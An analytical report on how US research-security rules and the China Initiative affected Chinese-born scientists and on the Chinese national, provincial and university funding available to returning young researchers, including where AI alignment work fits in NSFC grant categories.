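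A professor who resigns from an American university and moves to Beijing full-time has no federal award and nothing to certify, so the Chinese contract could meet several of the nine conditions without consequence under the Act. The risk arises while the researcher is still in the United States. A candidate for the Overseas Young Scientists Fund signs with a Chinese university before applying for the government's grant. If the agreement requires the candidate to apply for and win that grant, it could meet the sixth condition. That would be a problem for an assistant professor leading a federally funded project. Most postdocs are not named as lead researchers, so they would have nothing to certify.

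A professor who keeps the US post is in a much weaker position. Any Chinese university meets the second part of the test, and almost any benefit counts as compensation, so the outcome depends on the nine conditions. A short, disclosed summer appointment with no other obligations might be allowed. A contract like Lieber's would not be, because working nine months a year in Wuhan would create a conflict of commitment at Harvard. Disclosing a contract does not make it acceptable if it meets one of the conditions. The Act therefore discourages professors from combining Chinese and American posts but does not penalize them for leaving the United States altogether.

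### How China responded

China responded mainly by ceasing to publicize the programs. The Senate subcommittee found that references to Thousand Talents began disappearing from Chinese websites in October 2018. A notice that circulated around then, apparently from reviewers for the young scientists' program, told institutions to use phone or fax to invite candidates to interviews and to leave the program's name out of written invitations. The public lists of young winners that Huang and colleagues used to study talent titles end in 2018.

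In 2019 the Chinese government folded Thousand Talents into a broader plan for recruiting foreign experts. In 2023 Reuters identified Qiming, an industry ministry program that does not publish its recipients' names, as a successor to Thousand Talents. The Overseas Young Scientists Fund has been available to early-career scientists since 2021.

Keeping winners' names secret protected recruits who still had jobs or relatives in the United States, but it also made honest participants harder to tell from dishonest ones. A US university can check a professor's disclosure against a public list of winners. Without one, it has to rely on what the professor says or on affiliations in published papers, which a part-time recruit can leave out. Any apparent decline in part-time ties after 2018 may therefore be partly due to these ties becoming harder to detect.

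### Where the 75 percent figure comes from

Departures of US-based Chinese scientists rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, an often-quoted research brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. The brief summarizes *Caught in the Crossfire*, in which Xie and colleagues tracked scientists through the addresses on their papers.

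The brief's version is probably a misreading. Chemistry World quotes the supplement to the published study, which refers to "an accelerated departure rate (75% higher)" in the last three years, for departures to all countries. That could mean that the number of people leaving each year rose by 75 percent, or that the yearly increases in that number were 75 percent larger than before.

The study's totals fit a 75 percent increase in the yearly growth of departures after 2018 better than a 75 percent increase in annual departures themselves. Annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, for a total of 19,955 over the 12 years. If they rose by the same amount each year until 2018, and by 75 percent more than that amount in each of the next three years, the total would be about 19,957. If annual departures had themselves risen by 75 percent after 2018, they would have started from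 about 1,500 that year, and steady growth up to that point would give a total of only about 17,500. Under the first reading, annual departures rose by about 35 percent between 2018 and 2021.

Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48 percent in 2010.

For moves to China, the 2022 preprint gives yearly counts by field:

| Year | Engineering and computer science | All fields |
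|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77 | 370 |
| 2015 | 110 | 715 |
| 2018 | 196 | 1,062 |
| 2021 | 298 | 1,490 |

Moves to China rose by 40 percent from 2018 to 2021, the figure The Washington Times (2022) reported from the same preprint. They had already been rising by an average of 14 percent a year since 2010, and after 2018 they rose by 12 percent a year. More people left each year than before the Initiative, as the existing trend would have predicted. In engineering and computer science, growth in moves increased slightly, from about 12 to 15 percent a year, but the numbers were small.

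The dates are also imprecise. A scientist who moved in 2017 might not publish from the new address until 2019, so some apparent departures under the Initiative began before it. The data stop in December 2021, so someone who seemed to have dropped their US address that year could have used it again in 2022, which would inflate the latest counts. The pandemic also disrupted travel and hiring in the last two of the three years.

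### Fear among scientists in the United States

The same study's survey is better evidence of how scientists felt. It covered 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The Stanford center's brief reports that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had considered leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of this group said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Engineering and computer science faculty were among the most likely to be afraid and to avoid federal money.

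The true shares are probably lower. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, sent the survey through professional and alumni associations, including one for Chinese scholars in computing. Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt the Initiative had affected them were more likely to respond, and that respondents knew what the survey was for. Both biases would exaggerate the fear. Having considered leaving is also very different from accepting a job in China. In the same survey, 89 percent of respondents said they wanted to contribute to US leadership in science.

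### Effects on research and migration

Jia and colleagues tested whether the NIH inquiries affected scientists beyond those under investigation. They compared 35,140 US life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with partners in other foreign countries. After 2018, the group with Chinese coauthors published about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected based on the comparison group, and their work received about 10 percent fewer citations. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on collaboration with China.

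The comparison group also worked internationally, so a general disruption to foreign collaboration can't easily explain the result. A disruption specific to China could explain it, and Chinese pandemic restrictions may account for part of the later decline. In interviews, scientists described losing students and collaborators from China and switching topics to avoid new joint projects. Jia and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese coauthors became more likely to leave the United States.

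Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the China Initiative also affected researchers in China, cutting annual citations by 6 percent for those who had previously worked with Americans, compared with those who had worked with Europeans. If US scrutiny was meant to slow Chinese science, it had some effect, but it also reduced American scientific output.

Flynn and colleagues studied people earlier in their careers, using CVs that researchers had posted online. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely than other students to enter a US doctoral program, a 15 percent drop relative to the average. Many went to other English-speaking countries, and doctoral enrollment in China did not increase. The change seems to have begun in 2016, two years before the China Initiative. Flynn and colleagues attribute it to a general sense of hostility, which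 they date to the 2016 presidential campaign. But most students who enrolled in fall 2016 had applied the previous winter, so the campaign is unlikely to explain the start of the decline.

Their result for graduates is more relevant to returnees. Ethnically Chinese graduates of US universities became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job in the United States. Jobs in other English-speaking countries account for only about a quarter of that drop. Many of the remaining graduates probably went to China, whose early-career grants target new graduates and postdocs. But China was also spending heavily to recruit them in these years, so a comparison with graduates who are not ethnically Chinese can't separate the effect of American hostility from that of better offers in China.

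### Fewer part-time ties, or more full-time returns?

These studies do not show whether scrutiny mainly led scientists to give up part-time work in China or to move there permanently. Part-time ties did become less visible. The number of researchers listing both a US and a Chinese affiliation on their papers fell by more than 20 percent between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis cited in Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*. The South China Morning Post's *US scientists keep ties with Chinese peers despite crackdown* reports that the drop was sharper than for other pairs of countries, such as the United States and Britain. The pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, although China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries.

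Scientists who stopped listing both a US and a Chinese affiliation may have done so for different reasons. Some may have given up the Chinese post, as US officials wanted, while others may have resigned the American one and moved. Some may have kept both jobs and stopped mentioning one. A study could find out by following everyone who listed both countries in 2018 and checking which address they used a few years later. None of these studies reports that comparison.

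Scrutiny led some researchers with part-time posts in China to move there full time. Defense One reported that Weihong Tan, a chemist who worked at both the University of Florida and Hunan University, left Florida in 2019 while the university was investigating his Chinese ties and continued his research in Hunan. Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist who had faced charges that prosecutors later dropped, told Chemistry World that he had met several former US researchers in China, some of whom had lost their jobs after prosecution and were doing productive work there. Lieber took a full-time post in Shenzhen in 2025.

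Such cases can't account for much of the total. NIH's inquiries ended in 121 terminations or resignations over several years, and some of those scientists must have stayed in the United States or retired. Moves to China exceeded 1,000 in every year from 2018 to 2021. If scrutiny caused a large share of these moves, it did so by frightening people who weren't under investigation, but moves to China did not grow faster as fear increased. Scrutiny probably discouraged many dual appointments and pushed a smaller number of people to leave, while most full-time returnees would have gone anyway. The estimates for new graduates are the best evidence for a larger effect on departures.

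The two effects were closely linked for senior scientists. Hannas and colleagues point out that the prominent returnees they examined had worked with Chinese institutions for years before moving, often through dual appointments. Their examples include Zhu Songchun, an AI researcher who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence. A rule against dual posts forces such scientists to choose a country. Hannas and colleagues argue that China may gain more from scientists who stay abroad and keep up their ties. If so, the United States could benefit from ending those ties even if a few scientists then leave.

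None of the studies of US scrutiny has separate results for AI researchers. Jia and colleagues cover life scientists, Xie and colleagues combine computer science with all of engineering, and the main estimates by Flynn and colleagues pool 11 fields. The closest evidence is Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), which followed 100 researchers who had taken their first degree in China, were working at US institutions in 2019 and had a paper that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to companies or universities in China, and three were in other countries. Five of the 10 had become professors at top Chinese universities.

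That is close to the long-term stay rate of roughly 90 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang cite for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates, so there is little sign of an exodus among established AI researchers. The sample does not cover part-time posts or students who finished their doctorates after 2019, and there is no earlier group to compare it with. Even if scrutiny had doubled the rate at which these 100 people went to China, it would account for only five of those who went.

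## The national grant for returning young scientists since 2021, and the awards that follow it

An early-career researcher who wants to leave an American university for a Chinese one can apply to the Overseas Young Scientists Fund. Winners choose their own research topic, so the rules allow them to spend the grant of 1 to 3 million yuan on alignment.

### How an application works

Many candidates find a host by answering a university's call. Tongji University's *Join us! Apply for the NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas)* (2026) came from an institute that works on robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Tongji posted it on April 4, six days before the NSFC opened its application system. An institution that has never dealt with the NSFC can also host candidates once it registers.

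After signing with a host, candidates fill in an online form in Chinese or English. The NSFC's 2025 form has two main parts. In the first, candidates describe their main academic achievements and their own contribution to them. In the second, they describe their planned research in China, the results they expect, and the team and facilities they will have. The suggested limit for each part is 4,000 Chinese characters or, in the English instructions, 4,000 words, which gives people writing in English considerably more room.

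Candidates also supply a CV that names their graduate and postdoctoral supervisors. They can list up to five representative publications from the past five years and ten other publications, so a machine-learning researcher with 40 conference papers has to leave out most of them. They can also list ten other results, such as patents and invited talks. They must explain any gap in their education or employment. They attach proof of identity, their doctoral certificate, evidence of their job abroad, the agreement with the host and a signed integrity pledge.

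The host writes a recommendation explaining why it wants the candidate, what it already has in the field and what support it will give. It must also report on any intellectual property disputes, non-compete clauses, confidentiality agreements and paid side jobs, and its legal representative has to sign the form. Work in a corporate research laboratory counts toward eligibility, but this check could be awkward for someone leaving an AI company, because a researcher who knows how an unreleased model was trained may have promised not to disclose it.

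For 2026, hosts had to submit all application materials by June 15. Applications then go through two levels of review, and the NSFC pays the grant to the winner's host, according to The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents* (2025). Winners must resign from any job abroad, but only after they receive notice of the award, so unsuccessful applicants can keep theirs. The NSFC's guidelines do not give the number of grants available, so applicants cannot work out their chances.

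### Who qualified in 2026

Applicants had to hold a doctorate and have been born on or after January 1, 1986. After the doctorate and before June 15, 2026, they generally needed to have spent more than 36 continuous months in a formal teaching or research job at a well-known university, institute or company laboratory abroad. Anyone who had started full-time work in China before January 1, 2025 was ineligible.

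The NSFC can relax the 36-month requirement for people with a foreign doctorate and outstanding results. It does not define "outstanding" or set a minimum period of work for these applicants. Someone with a Chinese doctorate who went abroad as a postdoc must complete the full 36 months. So must anyone who earned a foreign doctorate through a joint program with a Chinese institution.

A researcher who received an American doctorate in May 2023 and began a postdoc on July 1 would have worked for 35 and a half months by June 15, 2026, about two weeks too few. Years spent on the doctorate do not count, regardless of how many papers they produced. The researcher could have applied only under the exception, and would have had to persuade reviewers that the results were outstanding as well as good enough to win. If the doctorate had come from a joint program, the researcher would have had to wait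 a year.

The exception is important in AI safety because many researchers working on large language models finished their doctorates recently. Without it, a new graduate who goes straight from an American doctoral program to an assistant professorship in Beijing could never qualify, because work in China does not count as foreign experience.

Researchers who are already back can still apply if they returned recently enough. The NSFC moves the dates forward from round to round:

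| Round | Cut-off date | Earliest full-time return | Longest time already back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | April 27, 2021 | September 1, 2019 | about 20 months |
| 2024 | April 15, 2024 | January 1, 2023 | 15.5 months |
| 2025, regular | April 15, 2025 | January 1, 2024 | 15.5 months |
| 2025, extra | September 15, 2025 | January 1, 2024 | 20.5 months |
| 2026 | June 15, 2026 | January 1, 2025 | 17.5 months |

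The 2021 dates come from the NSFC's first guidelines, and those for the regular 2025 round come from NSFC (2025). This window lets a university hire someone before applying for the national grant. However, a researcher who returns early may not have worked abroad long enough to qualify. A professor who started in Shanghai in February 2025 met the date requirement in 2026, but normally needed to have begun work abroad by early 2022.

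The NSFC has also tightened the rules. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *关于申报2024年度国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目的通知* (2024) shows that the grant was the same size two years earlier, but the foreign employer did not have to be "well-known", and the exception for outstanding results did not exclude joint doctorates. Since 2025, time abroad has not counted if the applicant also held a paid job in mainland China. This prevents scientists with dual appointments from using the foreign one to qualify for a grant meant to bring people home. In 2026 the NSFC added a limit of one application per person per year across the national talent programs.

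### The extra round of 2025

On July 30, 2025, the NSFC announced a second round of the grant for that year, which it called a "newly added" batch. It did not change the size of the grant or disclose how much new money was available. Peking University, Renmin University and others quickly published calls for applications. The East is Read connects the timing to the Trump administration's cuts to US research funding, but the NSFC said only that the round was meant to encourage more young scientists to come.

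The main change moved the cut-off for foreign experience from mid-April to September 15. This matters because Americans who finish a doctorate in spring tend to start postdocs in the summer or early fall, so they are still a few months short in April three years later. The September date let in people who had started between mid-April and mid-September 2022.

People who had applied in the spring could reapply in the extra round only if they had failed solely because of the dates and now qualified, according to Shanghai government's *SUTCM invites global talent to join new round* (2025), a call from the city's university of traditional Chinese medicine. Anyone who had applied in 2025 to another national program of the same level was also barred. The new applicants were therefore people who had just become eligible and people who had not applied in the spring. Some of the latter may have changed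 their minds since then about staying in the United States, but no published figures show how many applied or won.

### Was there a second round in 2026?

Some universities were advertising the fund again in August 2026, but probably not because a new round had opened, as one had the previous summer. A call that Shenzhen University (2026) posted on August 10 for its civil and transportation engineering college still uses June 15, 2026, as the cut-off for foreign experience. It does not mention a new round, whereas the Shanghai university's August 2025 call had "new round" in its title and gave the new September date.

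The NSFC's 2026 guidelines have a single deadline, and there is no sign that the agency announced another. The Shenzhen college was most likely using the spring's text to gather candidates for 2027. That would help the postdoc who was two weeks short in June. By the 2027 round, they would have well over 36 months abroad and no longer need the exception, provided they stayed in the job.

The NSFC does not seem satisfied with its recruitment, however. In July 2026 it invited proposals for a study of the institutional obstacles to recruiting high-level scientists from abroad and of what its grants could do about them. The study will receive about 300,000 yuan and run from 2027 to the end of 2028, so its findings will probably come too late for the next two rounds.

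### Grants for foreign citizens

The Overseas Young Scientists Fund is open to foreigners, including those with no Chinese ancestry. The NSFC also has a separate set of grants for foreign citizens only, which it set up in 2021. A scientist who grew up in China and later became an American citizen can apply for these too. NSFC's *Call Guidelines for Research Fund for International Scientists in 2026* has three levels, each for one or two years:

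| Level | Main requirement | Direct research costs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Doctorate since January 1, 2020 | 200,000 yuan |
| Excellent young | Doctorate since January 1, 2011, and at least an associate professorship or equivalent | 400,000 yuan |
| Senior | At least an associate professorship or equivalent, and significant international influence | 800,000 yuan |

Even the senior grant is at most 1.6 million yuan, and a scientist can hold each level only once. The conditions are looser in that recipients do not have to resign from a job abroad, though they must spend at least nine months a year at the Chinese host. If they have a full-time foreign post when they apply, that employer must be told.

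Spending nine months in China is hard to combine with a normal professorship anywhere else, and a professor who does so could lose US federal funding under the CHIPS Act. The grants make more sense for someone on long leave, someone without US federal funding, or a foreign postdoc who wants to try working in China before deciding whether to stay.

Applicants whose research raises questions of ethics or scientific and technological security must also upload review documents. The NSFC gives biosecurity and information security as examples. A project that develops attacks on language models to find their weaknesses might well count as information security, although the guidelines don't mention AI.

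The panels for the two upper levels met in June 2026. *基金委召开2个自然科学基金项目评审会议* (Shen, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that reviewers heard candidates' presentations, discussed them and voted. A deputy director of the NSFC had told them to judge senior applicants by their international influence, academic leadership and ability to train others. For the younger group, they were to consider the applicant's record and potential, the scientific value of the topic and the host's facilities.

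### The next steps for a winner

In 2025 the NSFC renamed its three main domestic grants for young scientists. Type C is the entry-level grant, Type B was formerly the Excellent Young Scientists Fund, and Type A was formerly the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars.

The Overseas Young Scientists Fund is the counterpart of the domestic Type B grant. In 2021 the NSFC barred holders of the domestic version from applying for the overseas one, and its current rules allow a scientist only one national program at each level. A returnee who wins the overseas grant would therefore normally aim for Type A, the next level up.

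Type A pays 4 million yuan over five years. In *China’s top young scientists rewarded with exponential growth in research grants*, Peng reports that the NSFC extended the scheme from 2024. When the first grant ends, the top 20 percent of recipients qualify for another 8 million yuan over five years. Half of these later get a third grant of 16 million yuan, which brings their total to 28 million yuan over 15 years.

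The final group is 10 percent of the people who had already won Type A grants, not the top 10 percent of China's young scientists, as Peng's article describes it. Jin (2026) reports in *国家自然基金委:今年35岁以下“青A”赛道选拔44人* that in 2025 the NSFC assessed 296 finished grants, renewed 62, and rated the performance of 18 as poor. If half of the 62 are renewed again, about 31 people will receive the full amount.

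A new track within Type A lets a few people skip the earlier steps. It is open to men under 35 and women under 38, whereas the Overseas Young Scientists Fund has the same age limit for both. Applicants do not need to be working in China yet. According to a summary of the 2026 rules from Northwest A&F University, candidates could apply with an employment contract or a letter of intent. Winners had to start work at the host institution by the end of November 2026 or lose the grant.

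NSFC director Dou Xiankang said in September that the foundation had chosen 44 people for the track, nine of them from abroad. They can expect support for 15 years, with the amount doubling after five years and again after ten. If the first grant is the standard 4 million yuan, the total would again be 28 million, but Jin's report does not give the starting amount.

Dou said the NSFC would set these researchers no short-term targets and would check only whether they were in the laboratory. In the same speech he spoke of continuing assessment every five years, so the later grants may not be automatic. Still, this is an unusual offer for someone whose research may take a decade to show results. A theorist working out how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves would benefit more from this offer than from three years of funding. But there are only 44 places across all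 of science, and Dou did not name the winners or their fields.

A young researcher abroad probably had to choose between this track and the overseas fund in 2026. The NSFC took Type A applications from March 1 to 20, before it opened the overseas round, and researchers can submit only one application a year to the national talent programs.

### The 2026 expansion of youth grants

In May 2026, the NSFC announced about 12,000 additional Type C youth grants, an increase of more than 50 percent (Li, 2026, *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026*). The increase helps returnees who don't win the overseas grant more than those who do. It followed a five-year plan that calls for longer and more stable support for young scientists.

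The NSFC's August results matched the promise. It awarded about 36,100 Type C grants in 2026, 12,046 more than the 24,051 it awarded in 2025. The success rate had fallen for several years, to 14.38 percent in 2025, because applications grew faster than awards. It must have recovered somewhat in 2026, since awards grew faster than applications that year, but it would have reached only about 22 percent even if applications had not grown at all.

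Dou put the extra money for Type C at 3.6 billion yuan, which is roughly 300,000 yuan for each additional grant. The smallest award from the Overseas Young Scientists Fund is more than three times that. A Type C grant can pay for a modest project, but not for setting up a laboratory to train models. Chinese academics value it as the first grant they run themselves, partly because it counts toward promotion and later applications.

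Returnees also need a job before they can apply for Type C. Under the NSFC's general rules for 2026, people outside mainland China who have no employment relationship with a host cannot apply as unaffiliated researchers. Type C therefore helps a young professor who has already moved, but a postdoc still abroad can't use it to secure a position, as they could with the overseas grant.

After Type C, researchers usually apply to the NSFC's General Program, which gives larger grants for topics the applicant chooses. Competition there was even tougher than for Type C, with a success rate of 11.56 percent in 2025. The NSFC increased the number of these awards by 3,400, or 14.8 percent, in 2026.

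Private prizes can add to this money. The Xplorer Prize, which Tencent finances, pays young scientists in China 3 million yuan over five years. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, has also given scholar awards in AI.

### What reviewers reward, and where alignment fits

The overseas fund judges an applicant's quality by whether experts in the field recognize their results and whether they have the potential to become a leader in it. The application form gives slightly more weight to past work. Its two main parts are the same length, but the instructions for the abstract are to focus on achievements and describe future work only briefly.

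This emphasis on the applicant's record favors people with strong publications, whatever their topic. It also leaves applicants fairly free to choose a topic, since reviewers mostly assess the person. A candidate could win with papers on image recognition and move into alignment after arriving, although the application would have to set out a main research direction.

Reviewers for the larger grants seem to have similar priorities. *基金委化学科学部召开2026年度青年科学基金（A类）项目评审会议* (Ye, Rao et al., 2026) describes a Type A panel in chemistry that met in June. The head of the NSFC's chemistry department asked reviewers to find the most creative projects and the best scientists, and to weigh past results together with the capacity for new ideas. Those reviewers were chemists who could recognize good results in their own field, but China has far fewer senior people who could do the same for alignment.

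Neither AI nor AI safety has its own category among the ten broad fields on the 2025 form for the overseas fund, so the lack of a safety category is little evidence of how the NSFC regards the subject. Both belong under information science, and research on AI policy could go under management science. Applicants then choose a narrower code and research direction from a menu. Someone who studies deception by language models could plausibly present the work as machine learning, natural-language processing or security.

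The choice could affect who reads the application. A network security specialist may see the value of a new attack on a chatbot but have little interest in whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached an answer, while a machine-learning reviewer might react the opposite way. Work that resembles an established specialty, such as defending models against inputs designed to fool them, should be easier to judge than a new method for supervising systems that people cannot fully check. The NSFC's published criteria don't penalize alignment, so any disadvantage would come from reviewers' unfamiliarity with it.

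The foreign-researcher grants have an interdisciplinary division, which might better suit work that combines computer science with philosophy or psychology. Applicants there must choose at least two of the NSFC's regular disciplines. The division does not offer the entry-level grant, so the youngest researchers, who are often the ones doing this kind of work, have to choose a single discipline.

Universities also influence the selection before reviewers see the applications. The host has to describe its existing strengths in the candidate's field, which is easier for a department with a large computer-vision group than for one hiring its first alignment researcher. In 2026, Tsinghua SIGS listed 18 information technology specialties it wanted, from compilers to underwater communication. The list did not include AI safety, though the school said it was not exhaustive.

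Winners are formally free to change topic, but the rewards for doing so are limited. The grant ends after three years, and the winner's next big application, for Type A, will again depend heavily on recent results. Huang and colleagues found that scientists who switch topics tend to be cited less, so a returnee new to alignment would be safer if they also kept publishing in their old specialty.

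## What cities, provinces and universities add to the national grant

Universities usually provide any large addition to a grant from the Overseas Young Scientists Fund. Cities and provinces also fund returnees, but some of their 2026 research grants exclude people who already hold a national award, so those grants mainly help researchers who did not win one. The local money that national winners can still receive is more often a personal benefit, such as a settling-in allowance or a tax refund.

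| Program in 2026 | Amount | Who receives it | Combining it with other awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, Pujiang scheme | 300,000 yuan over two years | The employer, for the project | Not for a topic that already has public funding |
| Shanghai, Oriental Talent youth track | Not stated in the notice | Not stated in the notice | Closed to national talent program and Pujiang winners |
| Guangdong, grant for young researchers from abroad | 300,000 yuan over three years | The project | Closed to national and provincial talent program winners |
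| Shenzhen, tax subsidy | Income tax above 15 percent of taxable income, up to 5 million yuan a year | The researcher | Open to national winners, but the city deducts its own talent awards |

### Shanghai

Researchers aged 45 or under can apply to Shanghai's Pujiang scheme if they came to China after January 1, 2023, or have already agreed on a job with a Shanghai employer. They must work in the city full-time, for at least nine months a year. The scheme has a special category for fields in urgent need of people, including artificial intelligence. This category pays an individual 300,000 yuan, the same as the ordinary research category. Its main advantage is that it explicitly admits postdocs if their institution recommends them.

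The ban on double funding covers only projects on the same topic, so a professor with a national grant to study deception by language models could presumably still apply with a separate project on the safety of household robots. If the professor leaves the job before finishing the project, the unspent money goes back to the city.

The Oriental Talent Program is stricter because it excludes the person. Its youth track in science and technology selects about 60 people a year and supports them for three years. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission bars national winners and anyone who has won a Pujiang grant from this track. A returnee without a national title must therefore decide whether 300,000 yuan from Pujiang now is worth giving up the youth track later. The commission's notice does not state what the track pays, which makes the choice harder.

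New arrivals can't enter the youth track immediately because applicants need 12 months of social insurance payments in Shanghai within the previous two years. Those in academic research must also have led a project at provincial level or above. Applicants must be Chinese citizens, so a returnee who became an American citizen is ineligible. Working for a designated institution helps, because its nominees skip the first round and at least 30 percent of the finalists come from such institutions.

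An alignment researcher would probably apply under basic research. Shanghai opened a separate Oriental Talent competition for "future industries" in 2026, but the commission's notice limits it to quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and nuclear fusion.

### Guangdong and Shenzhen

Guangdong designed its grant to help young researchers from abroad settle into Chinese research and stay in the province. Under the provincial guide, *优秀青年项目申报指南*, men can apply up to age 38 and women up to 40. Applicants generally need 24 months of work abroad after the doctorate, a year less than the national fund normally requires. Postdoc positions count toward the 24 months. Applicants can have arrived as early as January 2023.

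These terms suit people whom the national rules exclude. A machine-learning researcher who finished a two-year postdoc in Toronto and joined a Shenzhen university in 2024 returned too early for the 2026 national round, but could still apply for the provincial grant. The province pays before the work begins, but the grant is smaller. It provides 300,000 yuan, or 100,000 a year, and the total is less than a third of the smallest national grant.

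Shenzhen's tax subsidy can be worth more to a well-paid professor, and it goes into a personal bank account. The city refunds any income tax the recipient paid above 15 percent of taxable income, and the refund is tax-free. Under China's income tax rates, a professor with a taxable income of 600,000 yuan owes about 127,000 yuan and would get back about 37,000. On 1 million yuan, the refund would be about 118,000.

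Many returning postdocs may not qualify for Shenzhen's income tax subsidy. *深圳市粤港澳大湾区个人所得税优惠政策财政补贴申报指南（2026年）* (Shenzhen Finance Bureau, 2026) restricts it to foreigners, people from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and Chinese citizens with long-term residence rights abroad, such as an American green card. A Chinese citizen who spent six years in California on temporary visas could not claim it. Universities in Shenzhen advertise the subsidy to all overseas candidates, so a Chinese postdoc should check eligibility before counting it as part of the salary.

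Shenzhen used to give national winners far more. In 2016, winners of the Young Thousand Talents could enter Class B of the city's Peacock Plan directly, according to EyeShenzhen's *【Shenzhen's Policies on Recruiting Talents】Subsidizing talents* (2016). Class B then came with a personal bonus of 2 million yuan, four times the central government's own bonus to young winners.

Districts could add a third layer of funding. From 2018 to 2020, the Longgang District government in Shenzhen gave leading researchers an extra 50% of their higher-level award, up to 1.5 million yuan, in equal payments over five years. A scientist who qualified through a 2 million yuan city award would have received another 1 million, at 200,000 a year. The district's young innovators received only 100,000 yuan, also over five years.

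City governments can withdraw such benefits when their needs change. Qu (2021), in *Shenzhen seeks to slow down population growth with changes to incentive structures*, reports that Shenzhen stopped paying newly arrived bachelor's and master's graduates from that September, after its population reached 17.56 million, almost 3 million above the target. Officials promised further changes for newcomers under 35 with doctorates. The Peacock name is still used in some form. The 2026 tax guide lists "Pengcheng Peacock" awards for specially appointed posts among the awards that the city deducts from the refund.

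Shenzhen still recruits in AI. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Shenzhen announces plan to attract talent from around the world* describes a package of research funds, team support and living subsidies for leading people in AI and other favored industries. The 2016 amounts may no longer apply.

Some local allowances covered only people who arrived in a particular year. China Daily's *New High-end Talent Introduction Program* (2022) describes a scheme in one Guangzhou district for people who had moved to the city in 2021 to work in the district's key industries. The scheme offered a settling-in allowance of up to 1 million yuan to winners of a major national program and up to 500,000 yuan to winners of a provincial one. The allowance did not add to their research budgets.

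### What a university puts in the offer

Universities seldom publish a complete package with amounts. The low-carbon college at Shanghai Jiao Tong University is more specific than most, because it states a minimum for its matching research funds. It also offers the right to supervise doctoral students, an independent office and laboratory, and help with children's schooling.

Two universities in Shenzhen that hire AI researchers published their terms in January 2026. The Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) published its terms in *南方科技大学2026年诚邀全球英才依托申报国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金(海外)项目*. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen), which has a School of Artificial Intelligence, published its terms in *香港中文大学(深圳)诚邀海内外优秀人才加盟*.

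| Employer | Post | Research money from the university | Students and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong, low-carbon college | Tenure-track associate professor | At least as much as the national grant | Priority in doctoral admissions |
| SUSTech | Usually associate professor | Depends on government policy and the result of the national application | Partial funding for postdocs within a quota |
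| CUHK-Shenzhen | Not specified | "Sufficient", by the standards of leading international universities | No cap on doctoral students or postdocs |
| Dalian University of Technology, Panjin campus | Professor | Campus doubles the university's startup money | Four doctoral places in three years, plus staff posts |

Professors with the right to supervise doctoral students are not guaranteed any. At SUSTech, the number depends on university policy and the department's situation, so a new professor might have to wait for a place. The four places offered at Dalian are a firmer commitment than the "priority" offered in Shanghai. A professor at CUHK-Shenzhen would still have to find the money for a large group, although the university's offer sounds the most generous.

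Dalian University of Technology also doubles its settling-in allowance for people who join its Panjin campus, outside the university's home city. It probably has to pay more because recruiting there is harder. An AI researcher who takes the larger allowance could end up farther from colleagues and companies in the field.

SUSTech ties its research money to the outcome of the national application. In the first round of 2025, its applicants had a success rate of 38.67 percent, which the university calls its best ever. The call does not specify what a candidate would receive after a rejection, only that the university can treat special cases individually.

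Salaries vary as widely as research terms. In 2023, Fudan University in Shanghai advertised posts in data science and brain-inspired AI with a salary of "50" a year, plus "5" in guaranteed performance pay for the first three years. These figures are evidently in units of 10,000 yuan, for a total of 550,000 yuan a year before tax. In 2026, the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology offered $150,000 to $300,000 a year for tenured posts in systems science, according to *上海理工大学2026年系统科学学科海外骨干教师招聘启事*. At seven yuan to the dollar, the lower figure is nearly twice Fudan's total.

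The university offered the higher salary to more established researchers. It preferred candidates who already held a position abroad as assistant professor or higher, and it wanted several papers in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Science* or their sister journals. A strong alignment researcher with only conference papers would not meet the publication criterion.

A national title does not always bring a senior rank. Peking University's faculty profile *Yu Weihao* describes an AI researcher in Shenzhen who holds a national young-talent title and is an assistant professor supervising doctoral students. The Communication University of China in Beijing invites computer scientists to apply through it for the 2026 national fund and promises a faculty post, research resources and living support.

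Senior recruits can build much larger groups. Westlake University in Hangzhou, Zhejiang, hired Guo-Jun Qi, formerly chief AI scientist at Huawei's American research arm. He now leads 20 researchers working on image and video generation, according to Ling's *AI expert Guo-Jun Qi leaves US for China*. A national grant of 3 million yuan, even doubled, could not pay for a group that size for long.

### Computing as part of the offer

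Some employers offer access to a large computing cluster, which can be worth more to an AI researcher than a bigger grant. Peking University's School of AI for Science in Shenzhen lets faculty in relevant fields hold a second post at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in the same city. The second post gives them access to the laboratory's Cloud Brain computing platform for work such as developing large models. The school offered this, along with startup money and help applying to city and provincial programs, in *The First International Young Scholars Forum*, Peking University's invitation to a January 2026 event.

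The invitation includes access to the cluster but no fixed allocation, so the offer is hard to value without knowing how many hours a group can use and who gets priority when the machine is busy. A large, free cluster is worth much less if it is fully booked before a conference deadline.

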